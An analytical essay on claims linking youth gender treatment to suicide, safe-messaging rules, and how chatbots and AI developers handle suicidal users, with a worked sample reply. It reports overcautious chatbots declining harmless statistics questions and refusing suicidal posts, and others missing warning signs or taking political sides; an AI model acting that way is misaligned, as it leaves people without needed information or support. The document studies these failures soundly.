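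UnHerd, a British opinion site, published a sceptical response saying that only six of the children had gender dysphoria specifically recorded as a contributing factor. It called six deaths "six too many" but added that blockers wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. This makes the sceptical case carefully, but the article is wrong to say that the six confirm Appleby's findings. He had also counted six suicides among under-18s, but those were patients of one clinic, and nobody had linked the clinic's records to the database.

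Families' accounts can reveal harm that death records miss. In *Harming children*, Kennedy analysed data from trans children and their parents after the UK ban on blockers and reported worsening depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Such accounts can't show how much of the distress the ban caused, but they give the government a reason to investigate. Caroline Litman, a former NHS psychiatrist whose daughter died by suicide, met Streeting to discuss suicide risk among trans young people. According to Attitude's *Bereaved mother Caroline Litman accuses Wes Streeting of ‘discrimination based on transphobia’*, she felt his policy took too little account of how it might affect that risk. The department replied that it was protecting children from medicine "not proven to be safe or effective".

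Officials don't have to accept that the policy causes suicides to answer Litman's argument, but telling her that the subject is too dangerous to raise isn't a reasonable answer.

### When people use the guidance to remove criticism

Appleby objected to how campaigners discussed suicide. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that some commentators stretched his objection to argue that any suggestion of a link between suicide and restricted treatment must break the guidance.

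The Bureau's main example is an article in The Scotsman about the ban on blockers and its implications for Scotland. The article quoted a campaigner who directly linked the ban to a risk of more suicides. The director of a group that campaigns against trans rights posted a letter on X demanding that the paper remove the article, and the paper later did. The Bureau doesn't quote the campaigner or give the paper's reasons, so its account doesn't show that the letter led to the removal or that the article broke the guidance. If the only problem was a prediction of deaths, the paper could have changed that passage and kept the rest.

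The BBC took that approach after a complaint about one of its articles. According to PinkNews' *BBC accused of ‘deep-rooted transphobia’ after ‘censoring’ vital issues facing trans people* (2021), the BBC article included a prediction that one girl "will not make it" through male puberty. It also quoted an unnamed clinician who knew of several young trans people who had attempted suicide, some of whom had died. The BBC's complaints unit ruled that it was "appropriate to reflect genuine concerns about suicide" but that the article had referred to suicide too often and was one-sided. The BBC removed the clinician's testimony and kept the article online.

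*BBC faces legal wrangle over 'dangerous' coverage of transgender issues* (Johnston, 2026) reported that Bayswater Support Group, a parents' group, threatened in February 2026 to take Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, to court over BBC coverage. Bayswater relied on Samaritans' guidance to argue more broadly that linking gender questioning to suicide risk could deepen distressed teenagers' hopelessness. That is a good objection when a broadcaster says that a child will die unless their parents affirm the child's gender identity, but a poor one when a broadcaster says that gender-questioning teenagers as a group have a raised risk, because Samaritans expressly allows that. Ofcom said it would reply, but no ruling appears to have followed.

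Sceptical articles can be removed too. An article by the nurse Jason Watson in the July–September 2026 issue of the Australian Nursing and Midwifery Journal disputed the link between suicide and lack of treatment. The nurses' union that publishes the journal removed the article from its website and from downloadable copies after LGBTQIA+ members complained. In *ANMF (Vic Branch) Statement on ANMJ article*, Allan apologised for the "immediate and significant distress" the article had caused, but didn't identify a factual error or a breach of safe-messaging guidance.

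Watson's article contained serious errors, and a published correction would have told readers what they were. Its removal let his supporters claim that the union had suppressed an inconvenient truth, and left The Scotsman's readers without an explanation of what, if anything, was wrong with the article they had read.

### Whether a sentence is true and whether it is safe

Anyone who writes about suicide needs to ask whether a sentence is true and whether it is safe to say in that form. "Gender clinic patients are four times as likely to die by suicide" accurately summarizes the unadjusted Finnish result, but as a headline it could lead a frightened teenager to think that death is likely. PinkNews' *No evidence of ‘explosion’ in trans youth suicides after puberty blocker restrictions* similarly reports that trans people in Denmark had 3.5 times the suicide death rate of others, without saying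 how rare such deaths were. Adding the absolute risk and the other causes makes such statements safer and more informative.

A calmly worded answer can also make an unsupported claim. "Hormones prevent suicide deaths, and support is available for anyone who is struggling" avoids alarming language and offers help, but no study has shown that hormones prevent suicide deaths. The statement "Research has proved that hormones make no difference to suicide" is also calm but unsupported.

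Watson (2026), in *What are the facts regarding trans youth and suicide?*, is mostly measured in tone and ends with a crisis line number. But he says Appleby found that media reports had contributed to suicides, when Appleby only warned that they might. He also says the Finnish study indicated that treatment made suicide more likely, though that study couldn't show whether treatment raised or lowered the risk. The second error could frighten a young person who already takes hormones, just as a prediction of death without hormones could frighten someone who is waiting for them.

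### Sorting the sentences people use

The table applies both tests to six sentences, as someone might say them in an article or a public post.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Is it safe in this form? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These patients have a higher suicide rate than their peers, but deaths are rare. Several problems contribute to the risk, and help is available." | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| "Support and treatment for depression help." | Yes, for many young people | Yes | Safe |
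| "This ban may raise the risk of suicide for some young people." | Possible, but nobody has shown it | It depends on the context | Disputed |
| "This ban will kill children." | Nobody has shown it | No. It names one cause and predicts death | Unsafe |
| "Suicide in this group is a myth." | No | No. It may stop people noticing danger | Unsafe |
| "They only say it to get their way." | Not as a general claim | No. It may stop young people asking for help | Unsafe |

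The American guide on LGBT people and suicide advises against quoting suicide rates, which would rule out even the careful group statistic. But that advice is partly out of date, and Samaritans' approach is more useful to parents who need to know how large the risk is.

The sentence about treating depression is safe but can sound dismissive to someone who has asked for blockers. Madeleine told the Bureau that trans children are afraid to seek mental health support in case their gender clinic discharges them, and Samaritans has reported a similar fear among trans people. A clinic can make the sentence more helpful by telling patients that they won't lose their place if they are treated for depression, if this is true.

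People disagree about whether saying that a ban may raise suicide risk breaches the guidance. The commentators the Bureau describes would say it does, but the claim doesn't predict a death or rule out other causes. The American guide itself links some laws to suicidal behaviour in similarly cautious terms. The claim is therefore acceptable if the speaker adds that the effect is unproven and mentions other influences and sources of help. Repeating it in every paragraph could still make suicide seem the normal response to a ban, which resembles the problem the BBC's complaints unit identified.

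Sceptics often call suicide a "myth" when they mean nobody has shown that treatment prevents it. A parent or teacher who reads only the headline may conclude that these young people are in no danger and fail to ask a withdrawn teenager about suicidal thoughts. Death records from England and Finland show that the danger is real, though small for most patients.

The accusation of manipulation may be true of a few young people. Singal says that people online tell them to say they are suicidal to get blockers or hormones. But a parent can't tell from the words alone who is repeating a script, and someone who repeats it may also be suicidal. If, hypothetically, 30 of every 100 teenagers who mention suicide were exaggerating, an adult who disbelieved them all would dismiss 70 who were telling the truth, and some of those might not speak up again. UnHerd (2024) used the phrase "emotional blackmail"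 about claims politicians and columnists had made about suicide, but a suicidal teenager who reads it could easily think it also refers to them.

Often a writer can fix an unsafe sentence and keep its point:

- "This ban will kill children" could become "I'm worried that this ban will harm young people's mental health, and the government should measure its effects."
- Someone who calls suicide a myth could say, "Suicide is rare in this group, though more common than among other young people, and nobody has shown that blockers prevent it."
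- In place of the accusation of manipulation, a parent could say, "I don't know how serious this is, so I'm going to ask."

Rewording can't fix every claim. The evidence offered for the claimed surge in suicides among the English clinic's patients doesn't support it, because campaigners compared one suicide on the waiting list before the court judgment with 16 deaths from any cause after it. A description of a suicide method is unsafe in a public post even if it is accurate, though a coroner may need the details.

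The safer versions of the argument are less persuasive, mostly because they drop a certainty that the evidence never supported. Campaigners may feel that these versions are too weak to change a minister's mind.

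## What AI developers' rules require and how chatbots have behaved

Suicide-prevention bodies wrote safe-messaging guidance mainly for people who publish. AI developers have adopted similar rules for their models, even though a chatbot replies to one person, who can ask follow-up questions. California and New York also require some chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Chatbots respond fairly well to open statements about suicide, but they often miss warning signs that are indirect or emerge over a long conversation. The main studies weren't designed to test how chatbots respond when someone links suicide to gender treatment.

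### Publishing rules in a private conversation

One reason to apply the guidance to chatbots is that many vulnerable people use them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. A model that tends to phrase things carelessly may also repeat the mistake to thousands of people who ask similar questions, whereas a journalist's careless sentence appears in one article.

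People who ask a chatbot about this are also more likely to be at risk than the average newspaper reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people read an article about puberty blockers and 1% of them are having suicidal thoughts, while 50,000 people ask a chatbot whether a teenager could die without blockers and 20% of them are. The article and the chatbot would each reach 10,000 vulnerable people, although the article's audience is 20 times as large.

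The case for loosening the rules is that a chatbot can learn about the person it is answering. It can ask whether anyone is in danger now, explain a statistic that has frightened someone and correct a misunderstanding in its next reply. A newspaper can't do this, so it has to write for its most vulnerable reader. If a chatbot answered every user that way, a parent who calmly asked how common suicide is among clinic patients might get a crisis line number and no answer.

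Some of the rules therefore apply to private conversations better than others. Details of suicide methods are dangerous there too, since the user may be the person at risk. Blaming suicide on one cause is usually inaccurate in any setting. Limits on statistics or on how often a writer mentions suicide matter less when someone has asked about the subject and the reply can put the figures in context.

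A chatbot is less able to adapt than a therapist because it can't confirm that a self-described parent isn't a 14-year-old, and it usually can't check on anyone the next day. This is a reason to phrase even a factual reply so that it is safe for a teenager to read.

### What the developers have written down

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the *Model Spec* (2025, October version). Rules marked "root" have the highest authority, and neither users nor companies that build products on the models can override them. One root rule forbids models to encourage or enable self-harm and requires them to urge users in imminent danger to get immediate help.

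The rule also covers people who never mention suicide directly. OpenAI gives the example of a user who suggests that everyone might be better off without them. It wants the model to respond as supportively as it would if the user had mentioned suicide openly. The rule would probably also cover a teenager who says there is no point in going on if the clinic refuses puberty blockers.

OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 version added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When there is a credible risk, the model should encourage teenagers to involve parents, other trusted adults or professionals, and make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. The August 2026 version clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A question such as "How do I stop my child dying without hormones?" contains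 such a premise, because nobody has shown that the child will die without them.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its current constitution in January 2026. The company relies more on the model's judgement and less on worked examples than OpenAI does. The table compares the two companies' positions.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Never encourage or enable it, and respond to indirect signs of danger | Always give emergency contacts or basic safety information when a life is at risk |
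| Users under 18 | Allowed on ChatGPT from 13, with extra protections | Not allowed on Claude's own app, but the model should adapt if a user is clearly a minor |
| Uncertainty | Express it where it matters to the user | Show no more or less confidence than the evidence justifies |
| Contested politics | Describe the significant views without promoting an agenda | Give balanced information and normally keep personal opinions out |

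Anthropic lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal problems, but only if there are no signs of risk. This is a sensible compromise for a parent who has already spoken to three therapists and wants help reading a study.

ChatGPT now has a separate version for teenagers. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Parents who have linked their account to their child's can get safety alerts in "limited high-risk situations". Fortune (2026) reports that the teen version restricts content about suicide and self-harm.

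Those restrictions follow the guidance when they block descriptions of suicide methods, but a teenager who has read online that trans people die without hormones also needs a truthful answer. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that OpenAI accepts its automated systems can make mistakes. If the software mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the child loses the extra protection. A parent mistaken for a teenager may get an overcautious reply to a factual question.

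### Where the rules pull apart

These rules are each reasonable but can conflict when a user says a young person will die without treatment. The first conflict is between comfort and honesty. Agreeing that hormones are life-saving may seem supportive, but it makes an unproven claim and could increase the despair of someone who can't get them. If a model instead opens with the weakness of the evidence, it may seem to doubt that the person is suffering.

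OpenAI's advice on delusions, to affirm a user's feelings without affirming baseless beliefs, offers part of a solution. The same distinction helps with a teenager who fears dying without puberty blockers, though that teenager isn't delusional. The fear is real and deserves a response, even though the prediction is wrong for nearly everyone.

OpenAI wants teenagers at risk to involve a parent or another adult. That is good advice for most of them, but some haven't told their parents about their gender identity, and others are in conflict with their parents over treatment. A model that insists on involving a parent could lead such a teenager to stop talking. OpenAI's principles also mention other trusted adults and professionals, so a model can suggest a school counsellor or an aunt and still follow the principles.

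In its December 2025 announcement, OpenAI listed requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that need extra care with teenagers. A teenager who is secretly taking hormones bought online needs a doctor to know, for physical safety as well as mental health. A chatbot can refuse to help hide the drugs and still talk through with the teenager how to tell someone.

**Balance and accuracy.** When OpenAI announced an earlier version of its Model Spec, it said its models should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. A model that only reported that some people think bans kill children and others think the suicide risk is a myth might avoid promoting an agenda, but it would leave the user with two claims that go beyond the evidence.

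Balance is more useful for questions that evidence can't settle. Whether a 15-year-old should be able to choose a treatment with uncertain benefits depends partly on how someone weighs autonomy against the risk of regret. A model can explain why NHS England and Australia's NHMRC set opposite defaults without choosing between them.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly took a side in 2025 by calling medical treatment of transgender minors child abuse. One reported answer can't show how Grok usually responds. Opponents of treatment sincerely believe it is abuse, but that is a moral judgement that several major medical associations reject. A parent who has agreed to treatment would learn nothing about the evidence from Grok's answer, and a teenager taking hormones might conclude that their parents are abusers. A chatbot would make the same mistake if it told a hesitant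 parent that refusing treatment is abuse.

OpenAI's rules are not entirely neutral either. In one example in the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The approved reply states that major medical bodies have found that the practice lacks scientific validity and is linked to suicidal thoughts. OpenAI classifies the example as criticism of "pseudo-scientific" practices.

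The user in that example asked for one side of an argument, and many medical bodies oppose attempts to change a person's identity. But people disagree about what counts as conversion therapy, as the Trevor Project's criticism of the HHS review showed. If a model used the term as broadly as the charity did, it could discourage parents from seeking ordinary therapy for depression.

### What the law requires

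California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. A general-purpose chatbot could meet this definition, depending on how people can use it.

Operators must have and publish a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

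New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law was written with the suicide argument in mind, and both leave gaps. SB 243 requires a crisis-line referral when *the user* expresses suicidal thoughts, so its literal wording may not cover a mother who writes that her son is suicidal. A careful developer would give her the number anyway, because she may urgently need it.

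The laws also don't require the chatbot to be accurate about treatment. A reply that gave her a crisis line and then wrongly claimed that only blockers could save her son would satisfy the referral rule. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but those counts won't show whether the rest of the reply helped.

Interpreting the duty to prevent suicide content broadly could also do harm. If a cautious operator blocked the whole subject, parents couldn't ask the chatbot how common suicide is and would be left with whatever they had seen on social media.

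### Thirty questions put to three chatbots

Developers' written rules don't show how their models behave. In March 2026 OpenAI described the Model Spec as a target for its models, not a claim that they already meet it. Independent tests are therefore better evidence, but models change so quickly that most results soon apply to products people no longer use.

Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 clinical experts to rate how much risk a direct answer would carry, from very low to very high. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini each question 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude gave direct answers to all of the very-low-risk questions and none of the very-high-risk ones.

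The chatbots distinguished the extremes of the risk scale but did much worse in between, where most questions from worried families probably fall. Their chance of giving a direct answer didn't differ reliably between very-low-risk questions and those that experts had rated low, medium or high risk.

Gemini's odds of answering directly were about 90% lower than ChatGPT's. Not answering directly seems safer when a question is dangerous, but Gemini also tended not to answer harmless questions about suicide statistics. Someone who has heard that half of trans teenagers die by suicide needs those statistics to see that the claim is based on reported attempts, not deaths.

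The study tested single questions with no surrounding conversation, on models the companies have since replaced. It measured whether chatbots answered, which doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

### Tests with teenage accounts

For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, worked with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test chatbots in longer conversations. They used teen accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, and an ordinary account on Claude because it has no version for minors. The scenarios covered 13 mental health conditions, and the psychiatrists based them on how their own patients talk.

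All four chatbots had improved at responding to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. But in longer conversations their performance "degraded dramatically", and they missed small signs of a crisis spread over several messages. The organisation rated chatbots an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers' mental health support and advised teenagers not to use them for it.

A chatbot that does well on single messages can still be likely to miss a warning sign in a long conversation, even if its performance doesn't decline along the way. Suppose it misses 5% of warning signs and a teenager gives 20 of them over an evening. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is about 64%, because 0.95 to the 20th power is about 0.36. One miss may not matter if the chatbot catches the next sign, but it will matter if the missed sign was the clearest.

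The findings are plausible and come from people who treat these conditions. But they are mostly expert judgements about selected conversations, so they don't provide a reliable failure rate. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules on AI for children. Its figure of three in four teenagers using AI for companionship covers much more than talking about mental health. OpenAI retired GPT-5, the version of ChatGPT it tested, from the app in February 2026.

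OpenAI has begun publishing its own tests of how its models handle self-harm and other sensitive subjects with under-18s, according to its announcement of the teen version. These tests are more current than outside studies, but outside researchers should repeat them because OpenAI is evaluating its own product.

### What happens when models see suicidal posts

In the most detailed recent study, *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues gave eight models more than 3,000 real social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A ninth model then checked each reply for 29 possible faults, including ignoring what the person had said, giving wrong information and agreeing uncritically with a harmful belief.

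With a simple instruction to be kind and helpful, the models produced at least one fault in 13% to 64% of replies, depending on the model and the set of posts. The researchers then tried telling the models which warning signs a classifier had found in the post, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. Separately, they tried giving the models a response protocol they had written with clinicians. The table shows results for five of the models on posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts.

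| Model | Replies with a fault, simple instruction | With warning signs | With the clinicians' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18% | 19% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 57% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 64% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 72% | 3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64% | 63% | 5% |

Telling a model that a user may be suicidal didn't make its replies safer, and in several cases made them worse. On one set of posts, the share of Gemma's replies with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The errors included inappropriate advice to escalate and irrelevant or unreliable sources of help. Models also need guidance on how to respond to a user at risk.

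The protocol sorts posts into three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model should express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, explain where to get emergency and crisis help, and ask whether they are safe now. It should also encourage them to contact someone who can be with them. It shouldn't offer general advice or try to solve the problem, so it would have to delay answering a question about whether puberty blockers work.

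This reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons. The two exceptions both involved posts from X, where Gemini's fault rate barely fell, from 16.9% to 16.5%. In that test Gemini had to judge the level of concern itself, and when the researchers supplied it, the rate dropped to 2.1%. Gemini may have taken the posts for ordinary complaints and followed the instructions for low-risk users, which would be a serious weakness with teenagers who hint at suicide rather than mention it.

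The improvement probably looks larger than it is. The protocol limits crisis replies to about 150 words with no general advice, which leaves less room for any of the 29 faults. Several of the same researchers had also developed the checklist, so the protocol and the checklist reflect similar ideas of a good reply. Goel and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that suicidal people would find the replies supportive or be safer after reading them. Most of the eight models are also much smaller than the leading chatbots.

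### Refusing to talk

Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the suicidal posts, though most other models rarely did. To find out why models refused, Goel and colleagues used examples unrelated to suicide to record the internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In the two models that refused most, the same pattern of activity predicted which suicidal posts they would refuse.

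This suggests that the models were partly reacting to a person in distress as they would to someone asking for help with a crime, although the researchers don't claim to have proved it. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, refusals fell sharply but the replies got worse. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with a fault rose from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% for Llama. Developers can't solve the problem just by training models to refuse less.

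Common Sense Media and Goel's team differ on how long a chatbot should keep talking. Common Sense Media wants chatbots to hand the conversation to a human quickly, and criticises them for ending replies with questions that keep teenagers engaged. Goel and colleagues warn that a reply containing only a crisis number may not address the person's distress, and their protocol ends with a question.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because "Are you safe right now?" helps get someone to a person who can help, while "Would you like more coping tips?" has a different purpose. But the positions differ on a teenager who isn't in immediate danger and has nobody else to talk to that night. For that teenager, ending the conversation early has a drawback that Common Sense Media doesn't fully consider in its advice.

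Some families say chatbots contributed to suicides. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that several lawsuits allege this of ChatGPT and also allege that OpenAI failed to provide adequate safeguards. The rule against attributing a suicide to one cause applies to chatbots as much as to laws or clinics, and a court can find a company negligent without finding that its product was the only cause.

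### The test that would fit this subject

Earlier research on LGBTQ users offers limited help. Zilin Ma and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 people, 18 of them LGBTQ, about using chatbots for mental health support. Some valued being able to talk without being judged, but the chatbots could overlook users' circumstances, for example by suggesting that someone leave a hostile job without asking whether they could afford to. The study is now mainly of historical interest because chatbots have changed so much since.

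McBain's questions, Common Sense Media's scenarios and Goel's posts all concern suicide or mental health in general. None of the three studies was designed to test how a chatbot answers a user who says that a young person will die without blockers or hormones. None checked claims about the treatment, so a chatbot could do well in all three and still tell that user something false about it.

A suitable test would give a chatbot pairs of messages that differ in one respect. For example, a teenager might feel hopeless because a clinic has refused puberty blockers in one message, and because a school has refused a transfer in the other. The comparison would show whether the chatbot asks about safety in the second case but goes straight to the politics of gender in the first. Other pairs could vary whether the writer is a parent or a teenager, or whether the parent supports or opposes treatment.

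Researchers would need to score safety and accuracy separately. They should also continue each conversation for many turns, because Common Sense Media found the worst failures in long conversations. Detecting a modest rise in false claims would take hundreds of different messages of each kind, because repeating one message would measure only how the chatbot responds to that message.

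## Answering a parent who cites suicide risk

Suppose a clinician or website has warned a parent that their 14-year-old may die by suicide without puberty blockers, and the parent asks a chatbot whether that is true. The chatbot should first check whether the child is in danger now, then explain that the warning goes further than the evidence. It should treat the decision about blockers separately, because a family can protect a suicidal child tonight without making that decision.

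### Four ways to reply

| Policy | What the parent would mainly read |
|---|---|
| Repeat the supportive medical associations | "Leading medical groups say this care is needed and often life-saving." |
| Repeat the Cass Review | "The Cass Review found no evidence that this treatment reduces suicide deaths." |
| Decline and refer | "I can't advise on this. Please speak to a doctor or call a crisis line." |
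| Separate safety from treatment | "Is your child safe now? Nobody knows whether blockers affect the risk of suicide, but you can help your child whatever you decide about them." |

A parent who cites suicide risk wants to know whether the care is life-saving, so repeating the associations' statement that it is doesn't answer the question. The best argument for repeating it anyway is that a chatbot shouldn't overrule the doctors who treat these patients. The Endocrine Society (2024) calls the care "often life-saving" and says its guideline cites more than 260 studies. It later defended the guideline by adding that the panel used GRADE and that no outside body paid for the work. But the number of studies cited doesn't show how many of them measured suicide.

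*Supporting Our Transgender and Gender-diverse Youth* (2023), a post from the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), comes closer to the parent's question. According to Fox News' *AAP faces pressure over trans youth care*, the post warns of "a significant increase in depression, anxiety, risky behaviors, and suicide" when young people "are not affirmed". Affirming a child could mean using a new name, being kind or agreeing to a drug, but a parent who has just asked about blockers will probably conclude that refusing blockers is dangerous.

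The associations' positions also change, and a model can easily repeat an old one. In February 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) said that surgery should generally wait until adulthood (HealthDay, *American Medical Association Says Gender Surgeries for Minors Should Wait*, 2026). In March its chairman said people had mischaracterised those remarks and that the AMA still considers gender-affirming treatment medically necessary (Newsmax, *AMA Walks Back Remarks on Teen Gender Surgeries*, 2026). In 2023 the AAP reaffirmed its policy before doing the systematic review of the research that it promised at the same time (Becker's Hospital Review, *AAP reaffirms support for youth gender-affirming care, promises research review*).

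The associations' support for youth gender-affirming care is also politically disputed. In October 2026 the US health department (HHS) demanded that several of them explain it, according to Walker's *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care* (2026). *HHS Issues New Demands to Major Medical Associations and More*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of youth transition, calls the associations' agreement an "artificial consensus". A parent who shares that view might dismiss the whole reply, including any advice about keeping the child safe.

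Cass's conclusion rests on systematic reviews and addresses suicide deaths directly, and repeating it could calm a frightened parent. But someone who reads "no evidence that treatment reduces suicide" may conclude that the child is in no danger, or that blockers have been shown not to work. The quotation is selective, too, because Cass also wrote, "for some, the best outcome will be transition," as the American Psychiatric Association points out in HHS's *Supplement to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025). A model that always quoted the first line and never the second would be politically biased, even though both quotations are accurate.

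The best argument that declining to answer is safest comes from Common Sense Media, which wants chatbots to refer teenagers to human help quickly. In its tests, chatbots often concentrated on medical explanations and failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies. A model could easily make the same mistake by explaining how puberty blockers work to a parent whose child is in danger.

That advice is about teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support, though, and this parent is asking a factual question. Common Sense Media accepts that chatbots can give accurate information about conditions and treatments. A parent who is told only to see a doctor may go on believing the warning for months while the child waits for an appointment. If a doctor gave the warning, the referral sends the parent back to the source of the warning. Some parents will also take the refusal as a sign that the answer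 is too terrible to tell them.

The fourth policy works better because the family needs to know today whether the child is safe but has longer to decide about blockers, and the two questions depend on different evidence. The main objection is false balance. Supporters of treatment could say that a reply stressing uncertainty gives critics as much weight as the major American associations and nudges parents towards refusal. The American Psychiatric Association similarly complained that the HHS review was clear about the harms of treating but lacked scrutiny of the possible harms of withholding treatment. Opponents could object that calling the question open makes an unproven drug sound respectable.

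A model can meet both objections by judging each claim on its evidence instead of counting the organisations on each side. No study supports the prediction that this child will die without blockers, so it would be false balance to say that experts disagree about it. Informed people do disagree about whether blockers are worth having for other reasons, and the reply should say that both treating and waiting have drawbacks.

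### A sample reply

> Is your child in danger right now? If they have talked about suicide today, have tried to hurt themselves, or you aren't sure they're safe, it's important to stay with them and call emergency services or a crisis line. In the US you can call or text 988, and in the UK you can call Samaritans on 116 123. If a clinician gave you this warning, it's worth contacting them today to ask whether it was because of something your child said or did. As a general claim, the warning goes further than the evidence. Suicide is more common among young people who attend gender clinics than among others their age, but it is still rare. In English and Finnish records, fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients died by suicide in a year. Nobody knows whether puberty blockers change that risk. They might help your child in other ways, but they also have risks, and waiting can be hard for a child who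 is distressed about puberty. You can work through that decision with your child and a doctor, and you don't have to make it tonight. Whatever you decide, it can help to ask your child directly whether they have been thinking about suicide, to listen without arguing about treatment, and to put anything they could use to hurt themselves out of reach. If they seem depressed or very anxious, a doctor can help with that now, even if you're waiting for a gender clinic. It can also help to tell them that you love them and want to understand, even if you're unsure about blockers. How have they seemed over the past few days?

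### Why the reply says what it does

**The opening question** comes first because if the child is in immediate danger, the model should stop discussing blockers and help the parent get someone to the child. The next sentence includes parents who "aren't sure" because many won't know, and an unnecessary call does little harm. The reply gives two phone numbers because the parent hasn't said where they live. If the country is clear, the model should give only that country's number.

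**The sentence about the clinician** is there because a clinician, unlike a website, may have heard this child describe a suicide plan. The warning would then be urgent and specific to this child, even if the clinician was wrong to connect the risk to a drug. A model that answered with national statistics could persuade the parent to ignore the warning.

"As a general claim, it goes further than the evidence" answers the parent's question. Most parents will take the warning to mean that death is likely without blockers and avoidable with them, so the reply addresses that meaning rather than the literal one, which is almost impossible to disprove because any child *may* die. The reply doesn't accuse the clinician of lying, because the clinician may have said something more careful than the parent remembers.

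The next two sentences state that the risk is raised and give its size. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is deliberately cautious, since even the higher Finnish rate is about 1 in 2,000 a year. The figure is also only an average, which is another reason to ask about safety first.

Saying "Nobody knows whether puberty blockers change that risk" avoids promising either that the drugs will save the child or that they make no difference. The next sentence mentions possible benefits, risks and the difficulty of waiting, so that the parent doesn't mistake uncertainty for advice to refuse the drugs. The reply then tells the parent that they don't have to decide tonight, because blockers can't resolve an immediate crisis.

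The reply leaves out the recommendations of the AAP, Cass and NHS England because they don't show whether this child is safe. They do matter to the treatment decision, and the model should explain them if the parent asks.

**"Some things can help whatever you decide"** introduces steps that parents on either side of the dispute can take. The first is to ask the child about suicide. According to WHO, asking doesn't put the idea in a child's head. The advice also includes not arguing about treatment, because a child who expects a debate may say less.

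The reply includes advice to put dangerous things out of reach but doesn't list any, because a list could amount to a description of methods and the child might see the screen. A crisis line or doctor can go through the details with the parent. The advice makes sense because a suicidal crisis often passes, and a delay gives the child time to change their mind or get help. The WHO includes limiting access to the means of suicide among its main prevention measures. The strongest evidence comes from changes that affected whole populations, so it is less clear how much the advice helps in a single home.

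The advice about depression is to "ask a doctor for help", with no promise of a cure. Dialectical behavior therapy reduced suicide attempts in one good trial of teenagers, but results across different therapies are modest. *Effectiveness of Attachment-Based Family Therapy for Suicidal Adolescents and Young Adults* (Schulte-Frankenfeld, Breedvelt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a treatment meant to repair trust between suicidal young people and their parents. Across four randomised trials with 287 participants, suicidal thoughts were on average 0.40 standard deviations lower with this treatment than in the comparison groups. The confidence interval for this advantage ran from −0.12 to 0.93, so the true advantage could be large or absent.

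In the largest of those trials, suicidal thoughts fell to a low level in 33% of the teenagers who had the family therapy, compared with 24% of those who had supportive therapy with some sessions for parents. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Two studies of versions adapted for LGBTQ+ young people, with ten participants each and no comparison group, reported recovery rates of 87.5% and 11%. Parents therefore have no strong reason to wait for this therapy if another competent therapist can see their child sooner.

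The final question gives the parent a chance to describe changes such as withdrawal or poor sleep, which may reveal danger that a yes-or-no question missed. If the parent describes several warning signs, the model should go back to discussing the child's safety before it says anything more about blockers.

### What the evidence on family acceptance supports

The sentence about love has more research behind it than it may seem, but most of that research can't establish cause and effect. Campaigners often say that rejected young people are 8.4 times as likely to attempt suicide. That number comes from *Family rejection as a predictor of negative health outcomes* (2009), a survey in which 224 white and Latino lesbian, gay and bisexual adults aged 21 to 25 recalled how their families had reacted to their sexual orientation and gender expression during adolescence. Those who reported high rejection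 had 8.4 times the odds of having attempted suicide compared with those who reported little or none.

This is a ratio of odds, so the risk itself was less than 8.4 times as high. If 20% of the people with accepting families had attempted suicide, for example, 68% of the rejected group would have done so. That is 3.4 times the rate, which is still a very large difference. But someone who has attempted suicide may remember their parents' reactions differently, and the survey was not designed to study transgender people.

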